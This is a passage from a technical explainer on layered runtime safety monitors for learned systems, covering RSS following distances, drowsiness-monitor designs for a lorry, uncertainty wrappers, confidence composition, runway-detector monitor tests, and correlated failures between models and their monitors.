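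They instead formalise five rules of careful driving: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, be careful where you cannot see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The first becomes a minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 a_r) − v_f² / (2 a_f),

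or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a_acc is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car can brake at a rate of at least a_r, and the front car at a rate of at most a_f. If the front car is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, this reduces to the stopping-distance formula. A moving front car needs some distance to stop, which shortens the required gap. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, a_f is 8 m/s², and the other values are those of the earlier example, the gap falls from 43.3 to 18.3 metres.

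A learned planner can choose any action while every gap is safe. When a gap becomes unsafe, the rule requires the car to begin braking within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The definition of a safe gap ensures that no collision happens in the meantime, and the same argument applies to the next unsafe gap. The car can check each neighbouring vehicle separately and apply the strictest limit, so the calculation stays simple in heavy traffic.

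The rules guarantee that the car will not *cause* an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents.

Critics reply that if such a gate's assumptions cover the worst that can happen, the car will be too cautious to drive, and that otherwise the proof guarantees little about real roads. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, provide evidence for both parts of this argument, although they want to improve RSS rather than abandon it. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, funded their work and employed one of them. They calculated the required gap between two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), expressing braking rates as multiples of g (9.8 m/s²).

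| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1g | At most 0.3g | 1.4 m |
| 0.6g to 1g | 0.7g to 1g | 40.5 m |
| 0.05g to 0.1g, as on ice | 1g or more | 727 m |

No driver would tolerate a 727-metre gap on a dry summer road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise the problem and want regulators to set reasonable values. But a car can still brake harder than the value a regulator chooses. If the front car in the earlier example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the rear car needs 23.3 metres but has left only 18.3. Koopman and colleagues list other events that would break the assumptions: the car in front hits a boulder that has just fallen onto the road, the surface suddenly ices over, or the car in front swerves and reveals a much slower one.

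Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula does not cover. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² after one second. The rear car would stop first, so the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the front car slows down while the rear car is still reacting, and the gap shrinks by 4 metres before their speeds match. If the gap starts at less than 4 metres, the cars collide before either one stops. The original proof had assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, so Koopman and colleagues added a term for cases where it does not.

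Another objection, from *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), is that RSS states its rules as equations of motion without formalising them logically, so nobody can derive all their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* has since supplied a computer-checked proof for driving along a lane. The proof makes a mistake in that part of the argument much less likely, but it doesn't address the risk that ice will make braking weaker than the rules assume.

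Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small regions, such as "flat, dry motorway" and "hill with patches of ice", and proving a safe following distance for each. The car can then follow closely in good conditions and drop back in bad ones. They apply the same idea to hidden hazards, such as a child about to run out from behind a parked vehicle. The car should slow sharply only when there are signs of children, such as a ball rolling into the road, because traffic would stop if it assumed there was a child behind every parked vehicle.

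This answers much of the objection that a provable gate is too restrictive, because the car no longer has to assume ice in July. But the uncertainty is now in the choice of region. A car that mistakes black ice for a wet road will apply a proven rule with the wrong numbers, as the car with the faulty sensor did. To choose the region, the car must estimate the state of the road from cameras, weather data and brake response. If a learned model makes that estimate, it needs its own support check.

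## In what order should the layers run, and what happens when they disagree?

A car that sets its following distance from a learned estimate of the road surface runs the layers in sequence. The support check determines whether the car uses the estimate, and the estimate supplies the numbers in the rule, so an early mistake affects every later step. Engineers can arrange the layers in other ways, and the choice matters most when the layers disagree, as they did for the drowsy driver in wraparound sunglasses, whose image was unfamiliar but whose risk score was low.

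### Four designs

The simplest design sounds the alarm if any layer reports a problem:

```
if rule_broken or unfamiliar or score >= 0.7:
    sound the alarm
```

This monitor misses a danger only when all three layers miss it, but it raises every layer's false alarms. It also gives the driver the same signal whether their eyes are closed or they are wearing new glasses.

In the second design, the support check acts as a gate for the risk model, and the rule runs separately:

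```
if unfamiliar:
    show "driver monitoring unavailable"
else if score >= 0.7:
    sound the alarm
```

The gate stops the monitor from relying on a score that nobody has tested on similar images. It also discards some correct warnings. If the driver in the orange hat became drowsy and scored 0.9, he would see a notice instead of hearing an alarm.

The third design feeds everything into another learned model:

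```
p = combiner(score, distance_from_training_data,
             seconds_eyes_off_road, speed)
if p >= threshold:
    sound the alarm
```

A combiner can use weak signs together. For example, a score of 0.6 might justify an alarm when the driver's eyes have also been off the road for two seconds. But the combiner is itself a risk model, so it needs correct labels, enough dangerous cases and new data that resembles its training data. If nearly all the unfamiliar images in its training data show alert drivers in unusual hats, the combiner will learn to lower its output for unfamiliar images, including those of the drowsy driver in sunglasses. If most rule violations in the data came from alert drivers with narrow eyes, it may learn to give the rule less weight too. The firm could then no longer promise that three seconds of closed eyes will sound the buzzer.

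The fourth design keeps that promise by checking the rule first:

```
if rule_broken:
    sound the buzzer
else if unfamiliar:
    show "driver monitoring unavailable"
else if score >= 0.7:
    sound the alarm
```

A broken rule should override the other layers, but an unbroken rule should not cancel their alarms, because it covers only the danger that its author described. Rules also depend on measurements, which can be wrong. According to *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026), most tools that check rules against streams of sensor data ignore measurement error, so their verdicts can seem more certain than they are.

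### The eight combinations

For the lorry, the fourth design is the best starting point, but it needs a separate response for each combination of answers. These are defensible choices:

| Rule broken? | Image unfamiliar? | Score high? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Do nothing |
| No | No | Yes | Warn of drowsiness and suggest a break |
| No | Yes | No | Show "monitoring unavailable" and ignore the score |
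| No | Yes | Yes | Show "monitoring unavailable" and suggest a break |
| Yes | No | No | Sound the buzzer |
| Yes | No | Yes | Sound the buzzer, and slow the lorry if the driver does not respond |
| Yes | Yes | No | Sound the buzzer and show "monitoring unavailable" |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Do the same, and slow the lorry only if the steering also shows no response |

A broken rule and a low score from the learned model don't necessarily conflict. A driver reading a phone is wide awake, so the low drowsiness score and the buzzer for the broken rule are both correct.

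When the rule is broken on an unfamiliar image, the gaze software may be wrong too, because it uses the same image as the risk model. One design principle in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) is that a monitor should not share a dangerous failure mode with the function it monitors. A mistaken buzz does little harm, but braking a lorry on a motorway needs evidence from something other than the camera.

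The driver at four in the morning, who blinks slowly but keeps his eyes on the road, gets a high risk score without breaking a rule. If the firm waited for the rule to confirm the score, the risk model would add no warnings to those the rule already produces. However, the score may be wrong, as it is for the alert driver with narrow eyes. The evidence therefore justifies a spoken warning but not automatic braking.

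The opposite conflict, a low risk score on an unfamiliar image, is harder to resolve because neither layer provides evidence about the driver. If the monitor treats unfamiliar images as safe, it will miss a sleepy driver in sunglasses. But sounding the drowsiness alarm for every unfamiliar image would keep it going all night for anyone with new glasses, who would soon switch it off.

"Unfamiliar" should therefore be a third answer with its own response. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) similarly allow inconclusive verdicts from monitors that check formal specifications, because these monitors have access to only part of an execution. Kaakai and Raffi describe how Renault's weld inspectors classify each weld as compliant, non-compliant or unknown, and an "unknown" result leads to a deeper technical evaluation.

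A monitor in a lorry cannot wait for an evaluation, but it can use information that doesn't come from the camera, such as the time and the length of the shift. Suppose the warning threshold is about 2%, as before, and drivers are drowsy in 0.2% of minutes at 10 a.m. and in 5% of minutes at 4 a.m. after a long shift. With no usable image, the monitor should show only the notice at 10 a.m., but at 4 a.m. it should also suggest a break because the risk is above the threshold. This reasoning fails if whatever made the image unfamiliar is itself a sign of danger, for example when a driver covers the lens before taking a nap.

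A single probability cannot show how much evidence lies behind it. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, address this by dividing the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeping three numbers for each one. After r correct and s incorrect outputs, with a constant W that is usually 2 for a yes-or-no question, these are:

belief = r / (r + s + W), disbelief = s / (r + s + W), uncertainty = W / (r + s + W).

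With 49 correct and 49 incorrect outputs, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. With no outputs at all, uncertainty is 1. If the prior probability is one half, both cases give an expected reliability of 50%, but only the first shows that the model is unreliable. To estimate overall risk, Herd and colleagues weight each situation's numbers by the belief that the system is in that situation.

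### Uncertainty wrappers

Kläs and Sembach's uncertainty wrapper (*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, 2019) combines the answers with a fixed formula instead of a learned combiner. It separates three sources of error: limits in the model's general ability (model fit), problems such as rain or blur (input quality), and use outside the intended conditions (scope compliance).

The wrapper runs beside the model and doesn't need to know how the model works. For each input, it takes four steps:

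1. Measure quality factors, such as darkness, blur and rain.
2. Use a decision tree to place the input in a group with similar factors.
3. Look up that group's error rate, u_q. This is an upper bound, calculated from held-out data at a chosen confidence level.
4. Estimate the probability u_s that the system is outside its intended conditions, for example from its GPS position or from a support check.

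Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, derive the combining formula. Since nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions, they assume that the model always fails there:

u = u_q(1 − u_s) + u_s.

Suppose the lorry's model is wrong on at most 10% of dark images with tinted glasses, and the chance of being out of scope, u_s, is 2%. The total uncertainty is then 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.02, or 11.8%. If a hand covers the lens and u_s rises to 1, the total is 1 whatever the decision tree's estimate. The formula therefore acts as a gradual version of the gate.

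Kläs and colleagues apply the same formula to a camera that must recognise German stop signs, with a target of at most 0.2% unflagged misses. If the car is out of scope in 0.05% of cases, the permitted miss rate in testing falls from 0.2% to 0.15%. A runtime check that catches at least 30% of misses raises the permitted rate to 0.21%. A GPS check that catches about half of the out-of-scope cases raises it further, to 0.25%. If up to 0.1% of the test labels are wrong, the permitted rate falls back to 0.15%.

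They would not give an advanced OOD detector the same credit as the GPS check, because its detection rate is unknown. They recommend such detectors only as a last line of defence.

Published tests support the input-quality part of the wrapper more than the scope part. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) built wrappers for models that classify blood cells, using samples from 100 healthy donors. It left out the scope model because every sample came from the intended application. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) left it out of a wrapper for traffic signs for the same reason.

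Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, tried to supply the missing u_s, the probability of being out of scope. Their method measures the distance between a batch of recent inputs and the training data, then converts it into an expected error rate using a curve fitted to artificially damaged images of traffic signs. But an expected error rate is not the probability of being out of scope, and using it as u_s would count some errors in both u_s and u_q.

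### Composing confidence in the premises of a proof

The stopping-distance guarantee relied on accurate sensors and good brakes. An engineer can build a monitor for each such assumption and combine their outputs into one estimate of whether the proof still applies. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, developed a method for this:

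1. Prove that the system is safe if a logical formula over certain assumptions is true.
2. Build a monitor that estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and calibrate it.
3. Combine the probabilities with a function that suits the formula.

The formula can change with the situation. An earlier position paper by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. When it has detected an obstacle, the error in the measured distance matters and the risk of overlooking an obstacle does not. When it has detected nothing, the reverse is true. (The formula printed in the paper swaps missed obstacles and false detections, contrary to its own explanation.)

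If two assumptions must both hold and their monitors output m₁ and m₂, the simplest way to combine the outputs is to multiply them. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.09, while an equally weighted average is 0.5, which hides that one assumption probably fails. Ruchkin and colleagues compared five functions: the product, its square, an average weighted towards the less variable monitor, logistic regression, and a Bayesian method that updates its estimate at each step. The last two are learned, so they need joint data from both monitors.

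A composition is conservative if it never overestimates the probability of safety. The proof shows that the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so safety is at least as probable as the assumptions. So if the composed confidence overestimates the probability of the assumptions by at most e, it overestimates the probability of safety by at most e.

The composition function has to supply the other half. Suppose the monitors' calibration errors are at most e₁ and e₂. Ruchkin and colleagues proved that when the product equals x, the probability that both assumptions hold is at least

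max(0, x − e₁) × max(0, x − e₂).

With x = 0.8 and errors of 0.05, this formula guarantees a probability of only 0.56. The bound is loose, because even with perfect calibration it gives x², although the same conditions imply a probability of at least x.

The proof also requires the two assumptions to be independent at any given value of the composed confidence. Ruchkin and colleagues say that this is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. But when both assumptions must hold, a shared cause makes the product of their probabilities too cautious. If each holds 90% of the time, the product is 0.81, but the true figure is 0.90 if they always fail together. A shared cause is dangerous when either of two redundant sensors would be enough. If each sensor fails 10% of the time, assuming independence gives a joint failure rate of 1%, but the true rate is 10% if they always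 fail together.

The researchers tested the functions on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. One was an underpowered car that had to climb a hill within 110 steps (2,002 runs). The other was the underwater vehicle (194 runs), which had a fin stick in about a third of its runs. For each system, one monitor checked whether the starting or current conditions were among those covered by the proof, and the other checked whether the system moved as its equations predicted. In the table, the overestimate is the largest value of predicted minus observed safety in any of ten confidence bins, so a negative value means the monitor was cautious in every bin.

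| Monitor | AUROC, car / underwater | Overestimate, car / underwater |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions only | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.46 / 0.32 |
| Movement only | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.32 |
| Product | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.18 |
| Squared product | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.18 / −0.04 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.47 / 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 / 0.83 | −0.02 / 0.14 |
| Bayesian method | 0.76 / 0.92 | 0.57 / 0.22 |

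Every combined monitor ranked safe and unsafe cases better than either of its parts, but none was conservative for both the underwater vehicle and the car. The Bayesian method ranked the underwater cases best but overestimated the car's safety most. Penalising overconfidence during calibration did not make the product of the monitors' confidences conservative for the car, because the movement monitor became less conservative in its most confident predictions. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor to give early warnings rather than to make the final decision.

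### How long to wait before acting

A monitor receives new outputs many times a second, so how long an error lasts also matters. Kaakai and Raffi argue that a single wrong output rarely causes an accident in a well-designed system, because its engineers have removed single points of failure. Persistent errors are more dangerous because they leave time for something else to go wrong.

Many monitors use a persistence counter, which raises the alarm only after, say, 20 suspicious images in a row. This filters out brief errors but not lasting ones, such as those caused by glasses that the driver wears all night. Groß and colleagues measured the effect of lasting errors on traffic sign recognition. Their network misread 7.9% of single images. A majority vote over ten images would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time if the errors were independent, but it was wrong 3.7% of the time because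 the same fog or dirt affected the whole series.

Groß and colleagues also compared ways of combining the uncertainty of successive images. Multiplying the values, which assumes they are independent, made the estimates far too confident. Taking the highest value was safe but too pessimistic. The best method was a decision tree that also used the history, such as the share of earlier outputs that agreed with the vote. It could guarantee an error rate below 1% for about two-thirds of cases.

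A counter is also more likely to reach its limit by chance on a longer journey. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes an alternative for a different kind of monitor, which checks whether a learned safety certificate still fits a system's behaviour. Its statistical test accumulates evidence and limits the probability of a false alarm no matter when it stops.

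**Hysteresis**, which means using a lower threshold to stop the alarm than to start it, prevents flickering. If the alarm starts at 0.7 and stops below 0.7, scores of 0.69, 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 switch it on twice within four images. If it starts at 0.7 and stops only below 0.5, it comes on once and stays on. The support check also needs two thresholds, or the "unavailable" notice will flicker.

Uncertainty wrappers are especially prone to flicker. In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) point out that moving a pedestrian from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away can put the image in a group with a very different error rate. They tested five smoother alternatives. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising, but all five were harder to interpret and slower to run.

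**A latency budget** limits how long all this can take. Suppose a lorry leaves its lane four seconds after the driver's eyes close. If processing takes 0.2 seconds and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to respond, the monitor has at most 2.3 seconds to gather evidence. A two-second persistence counter just fits within that limit, but the three-second rule would warn this driver in time only if the lorry took longer to leave its lane.

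Slow checks should not hold up fast ones. Farhad and colleagues estimated that their comparison of recent inputs with training data needed 120 to 140 samples in a synthetic driving example. At ten images a second, that takes 12 to 14 seconds, which is fast enough to detect a new type of glasses but too slow to detect a driver nodding off. The rule should run on every gaze measurement without waiting for the risk model, while the comparison with training data runs in the background.

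### Graded fallbacks

A monitor can act earlier if its first response is mild. Kläs and colleagues list several responses to a doubtful output: switching to a less capable but proven algorithm, reducing speed, asking a person to take over, or carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Each does a different amount of harm when the alarm is false, so each needs its own threshold. The 2% threshold suits a chime. If slowing down unnecessarily on a motorway is half as bad as missing a drowsy driver, the threshold for slowing down is 0.5/1.5, or 33%.

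The mild response also produces evidence. Suppose the risk is 10%, so the monitor sounds the chime and asks the driver to press a button. If 80% of drowsy drivers and 10% of alert ones fail to press it, the risk after no response is

0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 47%.

This exceeds 33%, so the lorry should now slow down, although the original score did not justify it.

The hardest case is when every response is dangerous. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that a system trigger a minimum risk manoeuvre when conditions move outside those covered by its certificate, but a lorry in a narrow tunnel may have nowhere safe to stop. Rejecting the risk model's output there doesn't remove the danger. The monitor can only compare the expected harm of each remaining action, using estimates it has just flagged as possibly unreliable.

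Engineers can reduce how often this happens by checking earlier. As with Simplex, the system should continue only while a safe way out remains. If driver monitoring becomes unavailable two kilometres before the tunnel, the lorry can still prompt the driver to confirm that he is awake, or stop in a lay-by. The response can also depend on which assumption has failed, since a covered lens and a sleeping driver call for different actions. The position paper on confidence monitoring leaves how to design these responses to future work.

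## How much safety does each added layer bring?

A new layer helps only if it catches dangers that the other layers miss, and it also adds false alarms. Suppose the lorry's monitor divides driving into one-minute windows, and the driver is dangerously drowsy in 1 of every 1,000 windows. The risk model detects 90% of the dangerous windows and raises a false alarm in 1% of the safe ones. The firm adds a second layer that detects only 50% of the dangerous windows and also raises a false alarm in 1% of the safe ones. Either layer can sound the alarm.

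If the layers miss dangers independently, their miss rates multiply. Both miss 10% × 50% = 5% of the dangerous windows, so detection rises to 95%. If their false alarms are independent too, the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. For a million windows, 1,000 of them dangerous, this gives:

| Alarm sounds when | Dangers detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
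| The risk model fires | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Either layer fires | 950 | 19,880 | 4.6% |
| Both layers fire | 450 | 100 | 82% |

Even with the risk model alone, eleven of every twelve alarms are false, because safe windows are far more common than dangerous ones. Over a ten-hour shift, the risk model would sound about six false alarms, and the two layers together would sound about twelve.

The second layer raises about 198 extra false alarms for each extra danger it detects. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, as assumed earlier, the firm should not add this layer. But at 4 a.m. after a long shift, when drivers are drowsy in 5% of minutes, it produces fewer than four extra false alarms per extra detection and is worth having.

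The safety a second layer adds depends on how much its misses overlap with the first layer's. If one layer misses 10% of dangers and the other misses 50%, together they detect 90% if the second misses everything the first does, and 100% if they have no misses in common. Finding where a monitor falls in that range requires testing both layers on the same cases.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

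Dario and colleagues ran such a test on their runway detector. They used three monitors:

- **An ODD rule** checks that the aircraft is inside a "landing cone", which runs from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and also limits the aircraft's path and tilt.
- **A support check** applies a range check to an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges.
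- **An internal monitor** stores the ranges of the network's late-layer features on training images where the network was right, and rejects outputs whose features fall outside them. It is therefore an OMS monitor.

The 2,212 test images showed 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The researchers counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or if the overlap between its box and the true box was less than 70% of the total area the two boxes covered.

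They reported three figures for each combination of monitors, all as shares of the whole test set. The safety gain is the share of images that the network got wrong and the monitors rejected. The residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitors accepted. The availability cost is the share that the network got right and the monitors rejected. The last two columns below are not in the paper but follow from its results: the safety gain from rejecting the same number of images at random, and the error rate among accepted images.

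| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD rule | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 | 19.6% |
| Support check | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 | 19.9% |
| Internal monitor | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 | 18.1% |
| Rule and support check | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 | 19.5% |
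| Rule and internal monitor | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 | 17.6% |
| Support check and internal monitor | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors nearly halved the residual hazard, from 0.202 to 0.105, but they rejected 40.8% of the images. Rejecting that many at random would have reduced the hazard by 0.082, which is most of the 0.097 reduction. An output that passes all three monitors is wrong 17.7% of the time (0.105/0.592), compared with 20.2% with no monitor.

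Together, the three monitors did slightly better than chance. They caught about 215 images with errors, while random rejection would catch about 182, give or take nine. Most of the advantage comes from the internal monitor, which caught about 88 where random rejection would catch 47. The rule and the support check each beat random rejection by ten images or fewer. Those differences could be luck, especially since images of the same runway resemble each other.

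Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the combined gain, 0.097, is close to the sum of the separate gains, 0.127. This is weak evidence, since three monitors that rejected the same shares of images at random would also catch mostly different errors. Their combined gain would be 0.086, and their separate gains would add up to 0.101.

Measuring what each monitor adds to the other two is more informative. Adding the support check to the rule and the internal monitor led to the rejection of another 13.1% of the images. The network was wrong on 17.6% of these, exactly its error rate on the images that the other two had accepted. On this test set, the support check therefore did no better than rejecting the same number of those accepted images at random. When the internal monitor was added to the rule and the support check, the network was wrong on 39%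 of the newly rejected images, twice its error rate on the images those two had accepted.

The table is a little unfair to the ODD rule, because an aviation authority might not count rejections outside the specified conditions against the rule. Even so, Dario and colleagues judge the availability too low for safety-critical use.

### Where the support check earns its place

The researchers then corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. The ODD rule could not detect any of the corruption because the aircraft's position and angle stayed the same. The table below gives some of the results, again recalculated from the paper's figures. A monitor beats random rejection if the share of errors it catches is larger than the share of images it rejects.

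| Images | Network's error rate | Support check: images rejected / errors caught | Internal monitor: images rejected / errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20% | 19% / 20% | 11% / 20% |
| Mild fog | 24% | 40% / 37% | 13% / 21% |
| Severe fog | 29% | 95% / 96% | 17% / 27% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% / 16% | 17% / 16% |
| Mild noise | 32% | 99.8% / 100% | 15% / 12% |
| Severe noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 13% / 6% |

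In eight of the fifteen tests, the support check rejected more than 94% of the images. Rejecting that many is sensible under severe noise, where the network is usually wrong. But under mild noise the check also rejected nearly all the images, although the network was still right on 68% of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such noise is rare in practice.

The check also misses some kinds of damage that cause errors. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the check rejected no more blurred images than undamaged ones. The blur apparently left the four measured properties within their usual ranges.

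Within any one kind of damage, the support check is hardly better than random rejection at picking out errors. But it can reject far more images when conditions are bad than when they are good, so its value depends on how often they are bad. If one image in ten had severe noise, the check would reject 27% of all images and catch 45% of the errors. If only one in a hundred did, it would reject 20% of images and catch 23% of the errors.

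The internal monitor did better than chance on undamaged and foggy images but worse than chance on noisy ones. Under severe noise it caught only 6% of the errors while rejecting 13% of the images. Dario and colleagues explain that this monitor depends on the network's own processing, so whatever disturbs the network can disturb the monitor too. They therefore recommend running the support check first.

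### A combination built from many uncertainty measures

A different kind of monitor gave better results in a test on many more datasets. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) presents SPROUT, a monitor that calculates up to eleven uncertainty measures for each prediction. Some use only the input, such as whether its values are in the usual range or how well an autoencoder reconstructs it. Others use the classifier's confidence or compare its answer with those of other classifiers. A learned model then combines the measures to decide whether to reject the prediction.

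SPROUT reduced the share of undetected errors from 16.7% to 3.3% when the image classifier AlexNet labelled photographs of food. It did best with a simple classifier that was wrong on 22.63% of the records in a dataset of network attacks. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of that classifier's predictions, including every error, so almost all its rejections were correct. The improvement was small on two other image collections, of flowers and facial expressions.

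The researchers also calculated how heavily the combiner relied on each measure. For classifiers trained on labelled tabular data, comparisons with other classifiers accounted for about 87% of the total, and the range check and the autoencoder together for about 5%. For images, the autoencoder accounted for 9%. This agrees with the runway results on undamaged images, probably because in both cases the test data came from the same collections as the training data and so contained little unfamiliar input to detect.

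Despite SPROUT's success, a firm that has stronger classifiers available to check a weak one's answers could use one of them instead. SPROUT's checks also made classification four to five times slower.

### How one cause can defeat several layers

In the runway experiment, noise damaged both the detector and the monitor meant to catch its errors. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Three independent layers that each miss 5% of dangers would all fail together in only 1 in 8,000 dangerous cases. If a shared cause defeats all three in 1% of dangerous cases, the combined miss rate is at least 1%, which is 80 times higher. Improving the layers' performance in the other 99% of cases cannot bring the rate below 1%.

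Layers can fail together because they share sensors or assumptions, and these causes are the easiest to look for. In the lorry, one camera supplies the images for the risk score, the support check and the gaze measurements. Low sun behind the driver's head could spoil all three, while a sensor on the steering wheel would still work.

Separate sensors do not help if the logic that connects them contains a shared mistake. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that ran two of its engines dry over Europe in 2005, with plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers managed the fuel, and the system let the one it rated healthier control the pumps, but a fault stopped that computer's commands from getting out. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore it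 unless both fuel computers had failed. The same wrong idea of what "healthy" meant had disabled both the pumps and the backup warning. This could also happen in a lorry if the support check were able to switch off the buzzer.

Shared training data can make different models fail on the same inputs. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that errors were positively correlated across several kinds of model trained on the same tables of data. The errors of two neural networks were strongly correlated, as were those of two methods that combine many decision trees. Switching to a different kind of model therefore does not guarantee different mistakes.

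Language models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and two related models from Meta did so 97% of the time on one benchmark. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. If a firm upgrades both its main model and its checking model, the two may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

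*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one explanation. These correlations probably overstate how much the models share flaws, because the study measures error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that measure, three forecasters who all correctly gave each flip of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors.

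**Some inputs are hard for every layer**, even if separate teams build the layers from separate data. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of dangers overall. They miss 5% of the easy cases, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and 55% of the hard ones. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both layers miss

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%

of dangers, over three times the 1% that multiplying the overall rates would give. In general,

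P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the overall miss rates, and θ₁ and θ₂ are each layer's chance of missing a particular case. The covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby note that engineers typically don't know it and can't easily estimate it.

The error from assuming independence is largest when failures are rare. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives an example in which at least two of three unreliable components must succeed. The chance of failure is 33.8% if the components are independent, and their measured association raises it only to about 37%. In the example above, where misses are rarer, the same assumption was wrong by a factor of three.

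A firm can count how often its layers fail together instead of assuming that they fail independently. In a thesis, Khokhar uses such counts, including "double fault" (the share of cases that both components get wrong), to choose which components to combine. Collecting enough cases is difficult. If two layers miss the same 1% of dangers, a test with 200 dangerous windows will contain about two joint misses.

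### When retraining one layer weakens another

Even a reliable count can become outdated, because retraining a model changes which failures are left for the monitor to catch. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli showed this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), using a neural network that learned to drive a simulated car. They saved the network at five stages of training and paired each version with the same monitor, which used a laser distance sensor and a fixed braking rule. The network used different sensors from the monitor, as is recommended.

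The researchers ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed every drive that had ended in a crash and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds. The share of crashes it prevented is its coverage. With extra vehicles on the road, the second and fifth versions compared as follows:

| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
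| Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. Version 5 had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent. An engineer who applied the coverage measured with version 2 to version 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic levels, but the actual rate was 0.174.

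The same thing could happen in the lorry. Suppose the risk model misses 100 of 1,000 drowsy windows, and the buzzer rule catches the 50 in which the driver's eyes are closed. After retraining, the model misses only 60, but the driver's eyes are open in 55 of these, so the rule catches only five. The model misses 40% fewer drowsy windows than before, but the monitor as a whole now misses 55 instead of 50.

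Retraining the model can make the combined monitor worse only if the new version misses some windows that the old one caught. A firm can therefore run both versions on the same recordings and examine the new misses, especially those the rule also misses.

Terrosi and colleagues say their result proves that the effect exists, but they do not claim that it is common. Their car was extremely unsafe, with a crash every few kilometres at best, and their method did not allow the monitor's own braking to cause accidents. The monitor also reduced crashes for every version of the network. But the result rules out testing the monitor once and multiplying its coverage by the crash rate of each new model. They conclude that engineers need to reassess the whole system after every change to the learned part.

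### Multiplying by the chance that a layer is imperfect

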